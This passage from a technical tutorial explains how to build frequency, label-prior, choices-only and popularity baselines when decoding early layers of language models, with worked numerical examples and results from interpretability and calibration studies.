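|---|---|---|
| Restricted unigram | 7% | −6.6 |
| Embedding lens | 10% | −6.1 |
| Layer 8 | 12% | −5.3 |

The excess is 2 percentage points. With only the restricted unigram as a baseline, it would have been 5 points, most of which would have come from the last token of the prompt.

Layer 8 may have needed the context for more than 20 of its 120 correct answers, even though its two-point excess amounts to only 20 answers. Suppose layer 8 and the embedding lens are both right on 80 questions, only layer 8 is right on 40, and only the embedding lens is right on 20. The 40 questions are the ones to examine further. Layer 8 may also use the context on some of the 80, but accuracy can't show this because the last token was enough for a correct answer on all 80.

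These counts also give a rough margin of error. The difference between 40 and 20 has a standard error of about $\sqrt{40+20}$, or 7.7 questions, so an excess of 20 questions is 2.6 standard errors above zero. With 100 questions in the same proportions, the excess would be 2 questions with a standard error of 2.4, which could easily be due to chance.

Accuracy ignores everything below rank 1. If a baseline gives "Canberra" 1% and layer 8 gives it 8%, the layer has moved a long way towards the right answer, but it gets no credit if "Sydney" still ranks first. A companion measure is the average gain in log probability over the baseline. For $N$ questions $x_i$ with correct answers $a_i$, it is

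$$\text{Gain}_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2\frac{p_\ell(a_i \mid x_i)}{p_b(a_i \mid x_i)}$$

The Canberra question contributes $\log_2 8$, or 3 bits. In the table, layer 8 gains 0.8 bits over the embedding lens, so it assigns the correct answer about 1.7 times as much probability (as a geometric average). The gain can be negative even when the excess is positive. If layer 8 assigns another correct answer 0.1% where the baseline assigns it 6.4%, that question contributes −6 bits and cancels two gains like the one for Canberra. The median is therefore worth reporting as well as the average.

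The layer's distribution and the unigram baseline must cover the same tokens. Suppose layer 8 gives all capitals together 1% of its probability, and "Paris" 0.1%. Over the whole vocabulary, "Paris" has a log probability of about −10 bits. Among capitals only, its share is 10%, or −3.3 bits. The 6.6-bit difference reflects how little probability the layer gives to capitals in general, and it would dominate a comparison between the whole-vocabulary figure and a unigram baseline restricted to capitals.

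### Answers of more than one token

When an answer takes several tokens, the later ones are often easy to guess from the earlier ones. Gupta and colleagues traced three-token answers such as "New York City" through the 32 layers of Pythia-6.9B. On average, the first token reached rank 1 around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. When the model predicts "City", the prompt already ends in "New York", and a bigram baseline might well make the same guess. These results therefore don't show that the model computes the end of the answer before the beginning.

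Gupta and colleagues also conclude that later tokens are easier to predict once the first is given. Two of their results support this. They kept only tokens that the model predicted correctly, which left 409 first tokens, 846 second tokens and 924 third tokens for Pythia-6.9B. The model evidently got many third tokens right on questions where it had missed the first, presumably because the test supplied the correct beginning. They also examined wrong answers, which they identified with the help of another language model. The third token of a three-token wrong answer emerged earlier than the first in all four models, so early emergence of a later token does not indicate that the answer is correct.

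Pooling all tokens can make an early layer look far better than it is. Suppose 100 answers have three tokens each, and a layer gets 2 of the first tokens right, 30 of the second and 60 of the third. Its pooled accuracy is 31%, but it can't have produced more than 2 complete answers by itself.

The first token should therefore have its own score, taken at the end of the prompt before any part of the answer appears. For the whole answer, *The Depth of a Prediction* adds up the surprisals of the tokens $t_1, \dots, t_k$ at each layer, supplying the correct earlier tokens each time:

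$$s_\ell = -\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p_\ell(t_j \mid c,\, t_1, \dots, t_{j-1})$$

where $c$ is the prompt. Subtracting the layer's total from the same total for a bigram baseline shows where the gain comes from. Suppose layer 8 gives the three tokens of "New York City" probabilities of 1%, 50% and 60%, and the bigram baseline gives 0.5%, 50% and 60%. The gain is 1 bit, all of it from "New".

Dividing the total log probability by the number of tokens to make long and short answers look comparable brings the problem back. In this example, "New York City" has a total probability of 0.3%, or −8.4 bits. If "Paris" has 2%, or −5.6 bits, it is the more likely answer. But "New York City" scores higher per token, at −2.8 bits against −5.6 for the single token "Paris", because "York" and "City" are so predictable.

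A score based on supplied tokens also can't show that the layer would produce the answer. To check that, the tester decodes layer 8's top token, adds it to the prompt, and repeats until the answer is complete.

Shared first tokens cause a different problem, because a baseline built from whole names can understate how well a fixed guess scores on the first token. Suppose that in 100 questions about cities, the most common answer is "Paris", with 5 questions, but 12 other questions have different answers that all start with "San". Always guessing "Paris" scores 5% on the first token, while always guessing "San" scores 12%, even though "San" doesn't identify a city. For first-token scores, the tester should add up the frequencies of all candidates that begin with the same token. When the correct answer shares its first token with another candidate, it is best to score the whole answer.

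### Choosing the corpus and handling the tokenizer

Frequency counts should ideally come from the model's training text. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues could do this for Pythia-410M in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) because its training corpus, the Pile, is public. For most models, the tester has to use a substitute. Gupta and colleagues counted tokens in English Wikipedia, and *Bigram Subnetworks* used English web text. Wikipedia has many place names and few product reviews, so candidate answers may rank differently there than in the training data. If two corpora give different restricted-unigram scores, it is safer to use the higher one when computing the excess.

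Each model also needs its own token counts, because models split text differently. Gupta and colleagues recounted the tokens in Wikipedia with the tokenizer of each of their four models. Most tokenizers also assign a word different tokens depending on whether a space precedes it. In an example from Llama3-8B on a sentiment task, the two top-ranked tokens at several late layers were both "positive", one with a space and one without. The tester should decide beforehand which variants count as correct and apply the same rule to the early layer and the baselines.

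Many tests keep only answers that form a single token. This filter makes scoring easier, but it also selects for common answers, because tokenizers typically build their vocabularies by merging character sequences that occur often. It is likely to keep "Paris" and drop "Ouagadougou", for example. Frequency baselines do best on the questions that remain, so the tester should compute the baselines after filtering. A comparison of several models should use only answers that are single tokens in all of them.

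### The final layer also leans on frequency

An early layer may beat the final output because the final layers have adjusted for token frequency. Stolfo and colleagues found that Pythia-410M's output tended to be closer to the unigram distribution when it was more uncertain, as measured by entropy (the correlation between entropy and divergence from the unigram distribution was −0.63).

Researchers traced part of this effect to individual neurons in the last layer. They first fixed a neuron at its average activation and recorded how much the model's loss changed. They then repeated the test while holding constant the part of the logits that varies with log token frequency. For some neurons, the change in loss was substantially smaller in the second test, which means they act on the output largely through token frequency. These token frequency neurons, as the researchers call them, raise or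 lower each token's logit in proportion to its log frequency, which moves the output towards or away from the unigram distribution. The researchers also report such neurons in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1B.

*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) argues that one direction in the final hidden state, spread over many coordinates, carries the unigram distribution, and that these neurons all act on that direction. If so, anything else that adds to the hidden state along that direction, such as an attention head, would have the same effect.

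A small adjustment of this kind can change an answer. Suppose that before the last layer "Canberra" has a logit of 5.0 and "Sydney" 4.6, and that "Sydney" is ten times as frequent in the corpus. If the last layer adds 0.2 times the log frequency to every logit, "Sydney" gains 0.2 × ln 10, or 0.46, relative to "Canberra" and ends up ahead by 0.06. A general preference for common tokens has then replaced a correct early-layer answer with a wrong one, even though the model hasn't lost or overwritten anything specific to Australia.

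The adjustment can also lower common tokens and raise rare ones. One neuron in Pythia-410M does this, yet it brings the output closer to the unigram distribution. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* explains that this happens because the model, on average, favours common tokens even more than their frequency warrants. If a correct early answer is a common word, a correction like this could lower its rank.

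The tester should therefore run the same baselines on the final layer. If the final layer's wrong answers are mostly the restricted unigram's guess, a shift towards frequency is a plausible explanation for the early layer's advantage. A more direct check removes the frequency component from the logits $z$ of both layers:

$$z' = z - \frac{z \cdot v}{v \cdot v}\,v$$

where $v$ lists the log frequency of each token, minus the average over all tokens. If the early layer's advantage disappears after this correction, the two layers differed mainly in how strongly they favoured common tokens. The correction is crude, because it also removes any real evidence for an answer that lines up with frequency.

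The gain in bits is harder to interpret at the last layer, because it can differ from an earlier layer's gain even when both layers give the same answers. Stolfo and colleagues also studied entropy neurons, which change how confident the output is but have little effect on the order of the tokens.

### Layers are not stages of training

Several studies find that models learn simple statistics first. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) reports that models learn frequent tokens earlier in training than rare ones. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) describes an earlier experiment with five training runs of a 117-million-parameter GPT-2, in which the models' predictions first came to resemble unigram probabilities, then bigram probabilities, then those of longer sequences, up to at least five tokens. Both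 results concern the final output at different points in training, not what a finished model's early layers decode to.

Belrose and colleagues found that questions whose answers settled late in Pythia-12B's training also tended to settle in later layers. For each multiple-choice question, they used the tuned lens to find the layer after which the model's top answer stopped changing, which they call the prediction depth. They also used 143 versions of the model saved during training to find when its final answer to the same question became fixed. The two measures were positively correlated on all 11 tasks in their results, with rank correlations from 0.16 to 0.66 and a median of 0.53. With the logit lens, two of the correlations were negative.

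The link is moderate, and it concerns when an answer becomes fixed, whether or not the answer is correct. On LogiQA, a four-option test of logical reasoning, Belrose and colleagues report a correlation of 0.50, although the model's accuracy was 21%, below the 25% expected from random guessing. Part of such a correlation could arise if the model favors one option by default. On questions where it ends up choosing that option, its answer would settle early both in training and across layers, without any reasoning about the question.

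*Bigram Subnetworks* searches for the smallest set of parameters that reproduces bigram predictions, in models of up to about 1 billion parameters and at many points in training. As training went on, the full models moved away from bigram predictions, but the bigram parameters remained. In the finished Pythia-1B, 0.17% of the parameters outside the embeddings were enough for a correlation of 0.96 with bigram surprisal. The first MLP held the largest share of the bigram parameters throughout training.

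The effect of the first layer also fits this account. In GPT-2 large, the authors fitted linear maps from each layer to the final hidden state and measured how far each map rotated its input. The typical rotation fell from 70.5 degrees at the embedding to 46.3 degrees after the first layer, so that layer brings the hidden state much closer to the form in which the model predicts the next token. The authors consider this consistent with early bigram predictions but do not claim that the full model makes them. The result is a good reason to include the last-token baselines when testing an early layer, even when the model's final output goes well beyond word pairs.

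## Correcting for label priors in classification and multiple-choice tasks

Classification and multiple-choice tests allow only a few answers, so an early layer can score well just by favouring a label that is often correct. This preference may come from the examples in the prompt or the order of the options as well as from how common the label is, so the tester has to measure it from the layer's own answers rather than from token counts.

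### How one favoured label produces a good score

Suppose a test has 1,000 film reviews, of which 700 are positive. The tester decodes layer 10 and takes the higher-ranked of "positive" and "negative" as the layer's answer.

| | Layer 10 gives "positive" | Layer 10 gives "negative" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 680 | 20 | 700 |
| Negative reviews | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| All reviews | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

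The layer is right on 710 reviews, or 71%. Always answering "positive" scores 70%, so the excess accuracy is one percentage point.

Balanced accuracy makes the problem visible in a single number. It is the average of the accuracies within each label:

$$\text{Balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{680}{700} + \frac{30}{300}\right) = \frac{97.1\% + 10\%}{2} \approx 54\%$$

A layer that always gives the same label scores 50% on this measure, however uneven the mix of labels in the test. Layer 10 would also score roughly 54% if the tester cut the test down to equal numbers of positive and negative reviews.

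Chance agreement is the accuracy the layer would have if it gave each label as often as it does now, but to reviews picked at random:

$$P_{\text{chance}} = 0.95 \times 0.70 + 0.05 \times 0.30 = 68\%$$

Chance agreement can never exceed the score of the majority label, so it doesn't replace that baseline. It is most useful for a layer that favours the less common label. If a layer answers "positive" for only 100 reviews, all of them correctly, it scores 40%. That is far below the majority label's 70% but 6 points above the layer's chance agreement of 34%, so the layer does separate some positive reviews from negative ones.

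Layer 10 also distinguishes some negative reviews from positive ones. It answers "negative" for 10% of the negative reviews and about 3% of the positive ones, a difference of about four standard errors. Accuracy alone would not have shown this, because layer 10 gets only 10 more reviews right than always answering "positive" would, with a standard error of about 7.

A label prior matters even more when the tester looks only at the final layer's errors, most of which may have the same correct label. If 80 of 100 errors are on positive reviews, a layer that randomly answers "positive" 95% of the time is right on 0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 20 = 77 of them on average. The tester therefore has to compute chance agreement on the same errors used for the layer's score.

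### How options rise through the layers

Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens to record the average rank of every answer option at each layer on four tasks: answering MMLU questions (multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects), classifying the sentiment of film reviews, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Each prompt contained four solved examples.

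The valid options rose to the top ranks within roughly the first half of the layers, then mainly changed places among themselves. Pythia-6.9B's preferences for "positive" and for option A belong to this second phase, when the leading option on MMLU also kept switching. GPT2-XL, the smallest of the four models, showed extreme preferences for particular options.

Gupta and colleagues describe the first phase as collecting the options and the second as reasoning between them. The average ranks support the first description better than the second. If the middle layers barely distinguish A from C, a small change unrelated to the question can put either one ahead. Switching between options also gives the early layers several chances to be right, which inflates any count that accepts a correct answer from any layer. An average rank also doesn't show how a layer ranks the labels for individual reviews,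 since "positive" can lead on average while many reviews have "negative" first.

The researchers also tested the two phases without a lens, using activation patching, which replaces activations in one run of a model with the corresponding activations from another. They took the hidden state at the answer position from a sentiment prompt and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering an MMLU question. When they did this in an early layer, Pythia-6.9B still answered with a letter from A to D, but when they did it in a later layer, it answered "positive" or "negative".

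After an early replacement, attention presumably still has enough layers to bring in the MMLU options from the rest of the prompt. The test is good causal evidence about when the answer position commits to a set of labels. But the researchers scored only which set the answer came from, so the test does not show whether an early preference for one label depends on the question.

They then checked whether the tuned lens could predict this transition. Their criterion was the first layer at which the options filled the top ranks, with A, B, C and D as the top four tokens or "positive" and "negative" as the top two. The prediction matched the patching results in GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B but came too late in Llama3-8B. The criterion was too strict for that model, which had evidently already identified the kind of answer required. On sentiment prompts, its middle layers often ranked "neutral"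 near the top, although it was not an option. On MMLU, three of the four letters were in the top four, and sometimes one of the options appeared in lower case.

A tester can avoid this problem by adding up the probabilities of all spellings of a label and comparing only the labels. But this comparison always produces a winner, even if both labels rank in the thousands. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AnyJev Technical Report*, describe a tool that reads decisions from a model's next-token probabilities, and they report how much probability reaches the $K$ labels at all:

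$$m = \sum_{j=1}^{K} p(\text{label}_j)$$

In their main benchmark, the median $m$ was at least 99.5% for every model. With a faulty prompt format, gpt-oss had a median $m$ of 0.000, yet its answers still looked plausible. Early layers can be misleading in the same way, so the tester should report $m$ alongside accuracy for each layer.

Zhang and colleagues also used a trained affine map to decode the middle layers of eight models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and compared the option chosen at each layer with the model's final choice. In Mistral-7B, the two agreed on 32% of decisions at 59% of the model's depth and on 98.5% at 66%. The other models showed similar jumps, some only at the very end. Agreement with the final choice doesn't measure accuracy, but a default label could account for many of the answers in the long stretch of layers before the jump.

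### Calibrating with an empty input

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace et al., 2021) traced label preferences in GPT-3's final output to three sources. The model favoured labels that were frequent in the prompt's examples, near the end of the prompt, or common in its training text. With three positive examples followed by a negative one, a 2.7-billion-parameter version answered "Negative" for nearly 90% of reviews. On a topic task with 14 equally sized classes, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

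Their remedy, contextual calibration, replaces the test input with something that has no content, such as "N/A", and keeps the rest of the prompt. The probabilities that the model then gives the labels serve as an estimate of its bias. Applied to layer $\ell$, the corrected answer is

$$\hat y_\ell(x) = \arg\max_y \frac{p_\ell(y \mid x)}{p_\ell(y \mid x_{\text{empty}})}$$

where $x_{\text{empty}}$ is the prompt with the content-free input and the label probabilities in each run are rescaled to add up to 100%. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, "N/A" received 61.8% for "Positive" and 38.2% for "Negative". A review with 58% for "Positive" then has ratios of 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 and 0.42/0.382 = 1.10, so the corrected answer is "Negative". With two labels, the correction simply moves the threshold from 50% to 61.8%.

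If the decoding step adds a fixed bonus to one label's logit, the bonus multiplies the numerator and denominator of the ratio by the same factor, so it doesn't change the corrected answer. The method can therefore remove a preference that comes from the lens as well as one that comes from the hidden state. It also removes whatever the last prompt token contributes by itself, if the prompt still ends in the same words.

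Contextual calibration estimates the bias without using the test set, so an uneven mix of labels there can't distort the estimate. But it assumes that an unbiased layer would split evenly between the labels when the input gives no evidence for any of them. If 70% of the reviews are positive, leaning towards "positive" in doubtful cases is sensible, and removing that lean can lower accuracy.

A more serious problem is that the supposedly empty input may carry meaning that affects the model's answer. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. The accuracy of PaLM 2-S, a Google model, fell from 81.2% to 56.9%. The researchers suggest that the model treated the question and the sentence as a match because both were "N/A". The resulting bias estimate was far too high for one label, and the correction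 pushed the answers to real questions towards the other.

The choice of placeholder also affects accuracy. In one comparison on film reviews, Zhao and colleagues measured 66.5% accuracy without a correction, 69.1% with "the" as the placeholder, and 79.3% with a string of random letters. In their main experiments, they averaged the label probabilities from three inputs: "N/A", an empty string and a mask placeholder. This averaging is a sensible default for early layers too.

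### The median threshold

Halawi and colleagues set the threshold from the test inputs. In a two-label task, they count an answer as correct if the correct label's probability is higher than that label's median probability over the dataset. For question $x_i$ with correct label $y_i$, the condition at layer $\ell$ is

$$p_\ell(y_i \mid x_i) > \operatorname*{median}_j\; p_\ell(y_i \mid x_j)$$

In the review example, this means that the half of the reviews with the highest probability of "positive" get that label. If the probabilities for all the reviews are between 90% and 99%, the layer's uncorrected answer is always "positive", but the median still separates the reviews with higher probabilities from those with lower ones.

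For $k$ labels, Halawi and colleagues replace the median with the $\frac{k-1}{k}$ quantile. With four labels, the correct label's probability has to be above its 75th percentile, which each label exceeds on a quarter of the questions. Two labels may exceed their thresholds on the same question, or none may, so the method scores the layer but does not give one answer per question. A tester needs one answer per question to find cases where the early layer is right and the final output is wrong.

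The rule assumes that each label is correct equally often. If a share $\pi_y$ of the questions has $y$ as the correct label, even a layer that ranks every question perfectly can score at most

$$\sum_y \min\left(\pi_y, \tfrac{1}{k}\right)$$

With 700 positive and 300 negative reviews, the highest possible accuracy is 80%, because the rule labels only 500 reviews "positive" and so mislabels at least 200 positive ones. A layer with no information still scores about 50%. Under this rule, uneven labels in the test set therefore don't make an uninformative layer look good, but they do make an informative layer look worse than it is and can narrow the gap between two informative layers.

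Halawi and colleagues write that they balance the prompt's examples by sampling each label with equal probability. This balances the examples on average, but the median rule needs the test questions to be balanced too. The tester should count how often each label is correct in the test set before using the rule.

### Dividing out the batch average

Zhou and colleagues instead estimate the bias from the average probability of each label over a batch of $M$ real, unlabelled test inputs:

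$$\bar p_\ell(y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_\ell(y \mid x_i), \qquad \hat y_\ell(x) = \arg\max_y \frac{p_\ell(y \mid x)}{\bar p_\ell(y)^{\alpha}}$$

The strength $\alpha$ is 1 for a full correction and 0 for none. The method uses real inputs, so it avoids the placeholder problem. On 13 tasks, it raised PaLM 2-S's average accuracy from 66.2% to 74.4%, while contextual calibration lowered it to 62.4%. About 10 unlabelled inputs were enough for a good estimate. These figures are for final outputs, and an early layer may need more inputs if its probabilities are noisier.

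The batch average can't distinguish a layer's bias from a real difference in how common the labels are. Suppose a layer gives "positive" a probability of 95% on 350 positive reviews, 65% on another 350, and 40% on 300 negative ones. With the usual threshold of 50%, it classifies every review correctly. Its average is 68%, so a full correction moves the threshold to 68%, which turns 350 correct answers into errors and lowers accuracy from 100% to 65%.

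Zhang and colleagues found large losses of this kind in practice. They asked each question about many inputs and estimated the batch average separately for each question. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B's final output on 17,572 yes/no decisions.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No label correction | 81.4% |
| Batch average, strength 0.75 | 74.6% |
| Batch average, full strength | 70.7% |
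| Content-free input, full strength | 60.7% |
| Most common correct answer to each question | 73.6% |

After a full correction of either kind, the model did worse than giving the same answer to every question. Uneven labels probably helped cause the loss under the batch average, since the most common answer was right almost three quarters of the time. Uneven labels can't have directly distorted the content-free estimate, but the model may have strongly favored "yes" or "no" on the placeholders for other reasons. Zhang and colleagues do not isolate the cause. On two tasks with 20 options, the batch correction raised average accuracy by 1.5 and 0.7 percentage points.

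If the labels are uneven, the simplest solution is to estimate the batch average on a subset with equal numbers of each correct label. This uses labelled data, so the subset should not overlap with the questions in the final score. The same applies to tuning $\alpha$, which Zhou and colleagues did with 128 labelled examples. Tuning it on the test questions would fit the correction to the same answers used for scoring.

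### Estimating the correction at each layer

A label prior can change from layer to layer, as the middle-layer bias towards A on MMLU shows. For example, the average probability of A might be 55% at layer 16 and 25% at the final layer, with the remainder split evenly among the other options. Dividing layer 16's probabilities by the final layer's averages would not reduce layer 16's bias towards A, because those averages are all equal. The correction must use layer 16's own averages, decoded with the same lens as its answers. This takes little compute, since a single run on a content-free input provides the hidden states for every layer.

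The final layer needs the same kind of correction as an early layer. Suppose a corrected early layer scores 85%, while the final layer scores 80% without a correction and 90% with one. Comparing 85% with 80% would suggest that the later layers had made the answers worse. When both layers are corrected, the early layer scores 5 points lower than the final layer.

The tester should also estimate the correction on all the questions, before selecting the ones the final layer gets wrong. If 80 of the 100 errors are on positive reviews, a median taken over those errors alone would label at least 30 of the positive reviews "negative".

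### When a correction reveals information

A correction can show that a layer with a good score has no real information about the correct answer, or that a layer with a poor score does. For example, two layers might both produce the table of 1,000 reviews from the start of this section, each giving "positive" more than 50% on 680 positive and 270 negative reviews. The tester then raises the threshold to 75%, a value chosen on separate reviews.

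| | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews above 75% | 490 of 700 | 630 of 700 |
| Negative reviews above 75% | 186 of 300 | 45 of 300 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 89% |
| Balanced accuracy | 54% | 88% |

With the first layer, raising the threshold only replaces errors on negative reviews with errors on positive ones. The second layer already separated the two kinds of review well, but its values were too high for both. Zhao and colleagues found a case like the second layer's in GPT-3's final output. On one sentiment prompt, the usual 50% threshold led to frequent false positives, but a 68% threshold gave 94% accuracy.

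The accuracy of an early layer's uncorrected answers can therefore underestimate the information in that layer. Halawi and colleagues report that without calibration, GPT-J's early-layer accuracies were much noisier and, on some datasets, hardly distinguishable from the baseline.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures performance without a threshold. For two labels, it is the probability that a randomly chosen positive review has a higher value for "positive" than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. A layer with no information has an AUC of 50%, regardless of which label it prefers or the mix of reviews. A tester can report AUC to show how well the layer ranks positive reviews above negative ones, and uncorrected accuracy to show how often its top answers are correct.

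A high AUC at the second layer means that its scores tend to rank positive reviews above negative ones, even if its top answer is nearly always "positive". Stopping at that layer would have produced "positive" on 95% of the reviews, so the high AUC doesn't show that the model could have answered correctly by stopping there. To get the better answers, someone has to supply a threshold based on how the layer responds to other reviews or to a placeholder.

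Even if this makes the correction a kind of trained probe, in a two-label task any separation between the reviews has to come from the layer's values, because the threshold is the same number for every review. But a high AUC doesn't show what the separation is based on. The layer might respond only to words such as "awful", in which case it would fail on a review that calls a film "awfully good".

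### Rotating the options and withholding the question

Multiple-choice tests allow a correction that makes no assumption about how often each letter is correct. The tester runs the same question $K$ times and moves the options round by one place each time, so that every option appears once under every letter. Zhang and colleagues then average the log probabilities of each option. Suppose that the logit of option $i$ in position $j$ is the sum of a content score $c_i$ and a position bonus $b_j$. Each option receives every bonus once, so its average log probability over the $K$ runs is

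$$\text{Average}(i) = c_i + \frac{b_1 + \dots + b_K}{K} - R$$

The constant $R$ comes from rescaling each run's probabilities to add up to 100%. The last two terms are the same for all the options, so only the differences in $c_i$ remain. If a layer's preference for A doesn't depend on the content, all the options end up tied.

In practice, the bonus depends partly on the content. On two tasks with 20 options, Zhang and colleagues found that reversing the list changed the final answer on 33% of questions, averaged over eleven models. After averaging over rotations, reversing the list still changed 14% of the answers on one task and 18% on the other. On questions with two to six options, they found no measurable effect on accuracy. Rotation also can't remove a preference for a word such as "positive", because the word stays attached to its option.

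Even if a layer has no preferred letter, it may pick the correct option without using the question, because that option may be longer or more carefully worded than the others, or the only one of its kind. To measure this with a choices-only baseline, the tester removes the question but keeps the options and the rest of the prompt, decodes the same layer, and scores its answers against the original key. In this invented example, the test has 1,000 questions with four options each.

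| Readout at layer 16 | Correct |
|---|---|
| Always A | 27% |
| Options only | 36% |
| Question and options | 39% |

The layer scores 12 points above "always A" and 3 points above its own score on the options alone. As with the embedding lens, the items to examine further are those that the layer gets right only with the fuller input.

If the solved examples in the prompt keep their questions but the last item has none, the mismatch may lower the score for reasons unrelated to the options. Removing the questions from the examples as well avoids this but changes more of the prompt. It is more cautious to run both versions and use the higher score.

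A high choices-only score doesn't prove that the test is badly written. Given only "Canberra", "Sydney", "Melbourne" and "Perth", a model might infer that the question is about Australia's capital and use a stored fact to choose "Canberra". The score still belongs in the baseline, because if a layer gives the same answer without the question, that answer isn't evidence that the layer used the question.

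In tasks that ask whether one sentence follows from another, the answer options are the same for every example, so showing the model only the options would measure only the label prior. The equivalent control is to withhold one of the two sentences. If layer 16 does as well with only the second sentence as with both, its score is no evidence that it compares them.

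## Separating popular answers from recalled facts

Factual questions usually come without answer options, but an early layer can still favour one answer for each type of question. "English" is a good guess for a country's official language, much as "positive" was for the film reviews. The tester has to measure how much of a layer's score such guesses explain, without discounting facts that the model learned well because its training text mentions them often.

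### The majority-answer baseline

Researchers call a type of factual question a relation, such as a country's official language or a person's place of birth. The majority-answer baseline always gives the most common correct answer for the relation. If relation $r$ has $N_r$ questions, and answer $a$ is correct for $n_r(a)$ of them, the baseline scores

$$\text{Majority}_r = \frac{\max_a n_r(a)}{N_r}$$

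Suppose a test asks for the official language of 100 countries, with one accepted answer each, and "English" is correct for 30 of them. The baseline scores 30%. These are invented results for an early layer:

| | Layer gives "English" | Layer gives another language | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries where the answer is English | 28 (all correct) | 2 | 30 |
| Other countries | 57 | 13 (6 correct) | 70 |
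| All countries | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The layer is right on 34 countries, so its excess accuracy is 4 percentage points. But 28 of the 34 correct answers are "English", and the layer is right on only 6 (9%) of the 70 countries with a different language. It gives "English" for 93% of the English-speaking countries and 81% of the others. This difference is slightly less than two standard errors, so it is weak evidence that the layer's choice of "English" depends on the country.

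The six other correct answers are more promising. Suppose the layer's 15 answers other than "English" are "French" for 9 countries and "Spanish" for 6, and that French is correct for 12 of the 100 countries and Spanish for 10. If the layer had assigned these 15 answers to countries at random, it would have got about 1.7 right on average (9 × 0.12 + 6 × 0.10). It got six right, so those six countries are the ones to examine further.

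Each relation needs its own majority answer. Suppose the tester adds 100 questions about the continent of each country, where "Africa" is correct for 28, and 100 about capitals, where every answer occurs once. A guesser who gives the most common answer for each relation scores (30 + 28 + 1)/300, or about 20%, while one who answers "English" to all 300 questions scores only 10%. A layer with 20% accuracy therefore does no better than a guesser who knows the type of question, even though it scores twice as high as answering "English" every time.

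The baseline can be too high when a relation has few questions. With five questions and five different answers, it scores 20%, although a guess chosen in advance might well score 0%. For small relations, a better baseline is the most common answer in a larger list of facts of the same type, scored on the test questions.

### Popular answers and popular subjects

A layer can get some answers right by producing popular ones, even if it has recalled nothing about the subject, so the tester should always control for answer popularity. The popularity of the subject doesn't reveal the answer in this way, but it does affect what the model learns. A model was probably trained on more text about a well-known person, so it is more likely to have learned that person's birthplace. Controlling for subject popularity as if it were another source of lucky answers can therefore remove the knowledge that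 the test is meant to find.

For example, a test might have 100 questions about well-known people and 100 about obscure people, with these invented results:

| Subjects | Layer 16 | Majority answer | Average accuracy at this level of popularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| Obscure | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Subtracting the average accuracy at each level of popularity leaves no excess in either group and discards all 60 correct answers about well-known people. Subtracting the majority-answer baseline instead leaves an excess of 50 points for the well-known people and none for the obscure ones, as one would expect if the model had learned facts about the people it read about most.

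Subject popularity can still distort a comparison, because well-known subjects may have different answers from obscure ones. If the well-known people in a dataset are more often American, a layer that gives "United States" for everyone's citizenship will do better on them. The tester can account for this by computing the majority-answer baseline separately for each popularity group.

Leaving out obscure subjects would also discard some of the most interesting cases. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model usually produced it when given the original article text leading up to it. They counted an encoded fact as recalled only if the model also answered four separate questions correctly more often than not, two of which reversed the fact by asking for its subject.

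They then compared facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages in their sample. The table gives the results for Gemini-3-Pro when it answered without intermediate reasoning.

| | Least-viewed pages | Most-viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Encoded facts that the model recalled | 63.3% | 84.6% |

Multiplying these figures shows that the model had encoded but couldn't directly recall about 35% of the facts from little-viewed pages, compared with 15% of those from popular pages. If some early-layer answers reveal facts that a model has stored but fails to output, rare facts are a good place to look for such answers.

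However, this result may not hold for the smaller models in most layer-by-layer studies. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemma3-1B had failed to encode 85% of the facts, and Gemma3-27B 23%. The gap in encoding between rare and popular facts was also much larger in Gemma3-4B than in the largest models. In a model of that size, a wrong answer about an obscure subject may mean that the model never encoded the fact. The study tested only outputs, so it doesn't show whether any layer favours the right answer when recall fails.

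### Choosing a measure of popularity

Ideally, the tester would know how often the model saw each fact in training. Most tests have to use something easier to count.

| Measure | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Page views | Visits to an entity's Wikipedia page | Reflects what people read, not what the model was trained on |
| Link counts | Links to the page from other articles | Largely misses repeated mentions within an article |
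| Mention counts | Training passages that refer to the entity | Hard to count when names are ambiguous |
| Subject–answer co-occurrence | Training passages that refer to both entities | Includes passages that don't state the fact |

Page views are the usual choice because PopQA, the question set that Ruscio and Thompson used, provides them for both the subject and the answer. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) tested how well page views work. They trained 12 models of up to 1 billion parameters on English Wikipedia and recorded which entities appear in each training passage. This let them compare a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on PopQA with five measures: page views of the subject, page views of the answer, passages mentioning the subject, passages mentioning the answer, and passages mentioning both.

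The number of passages mentioning both the subject and the answer tracked accuracy best, and the researchers report the same trend for models trained on more than Wikipedia. Accuracy was 66% on questions where the two often appeared together, but 7.4% on PopQA as a whole. The comparison did not include link counts. These are probably closer to mention counts than page views are, but Wikipedia's guidelines recommend linking only the first mention of an entity in an article.

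A simple text search is a poor way to count mentions of an entity. "Buffalo" can be a city, a football team or an animal, and a passage may refer to the team only as "the Bills" or "the team". Gottesman and colleagues combined Wikipedia's links with software that identifies entities and works out what pronouns and descriptions refer to. More than 97% of the passages they retrieved were about the right entity. A text search that ignored capitalization and included alternative names dropped to 27% accuracy as it retrieved more passages.

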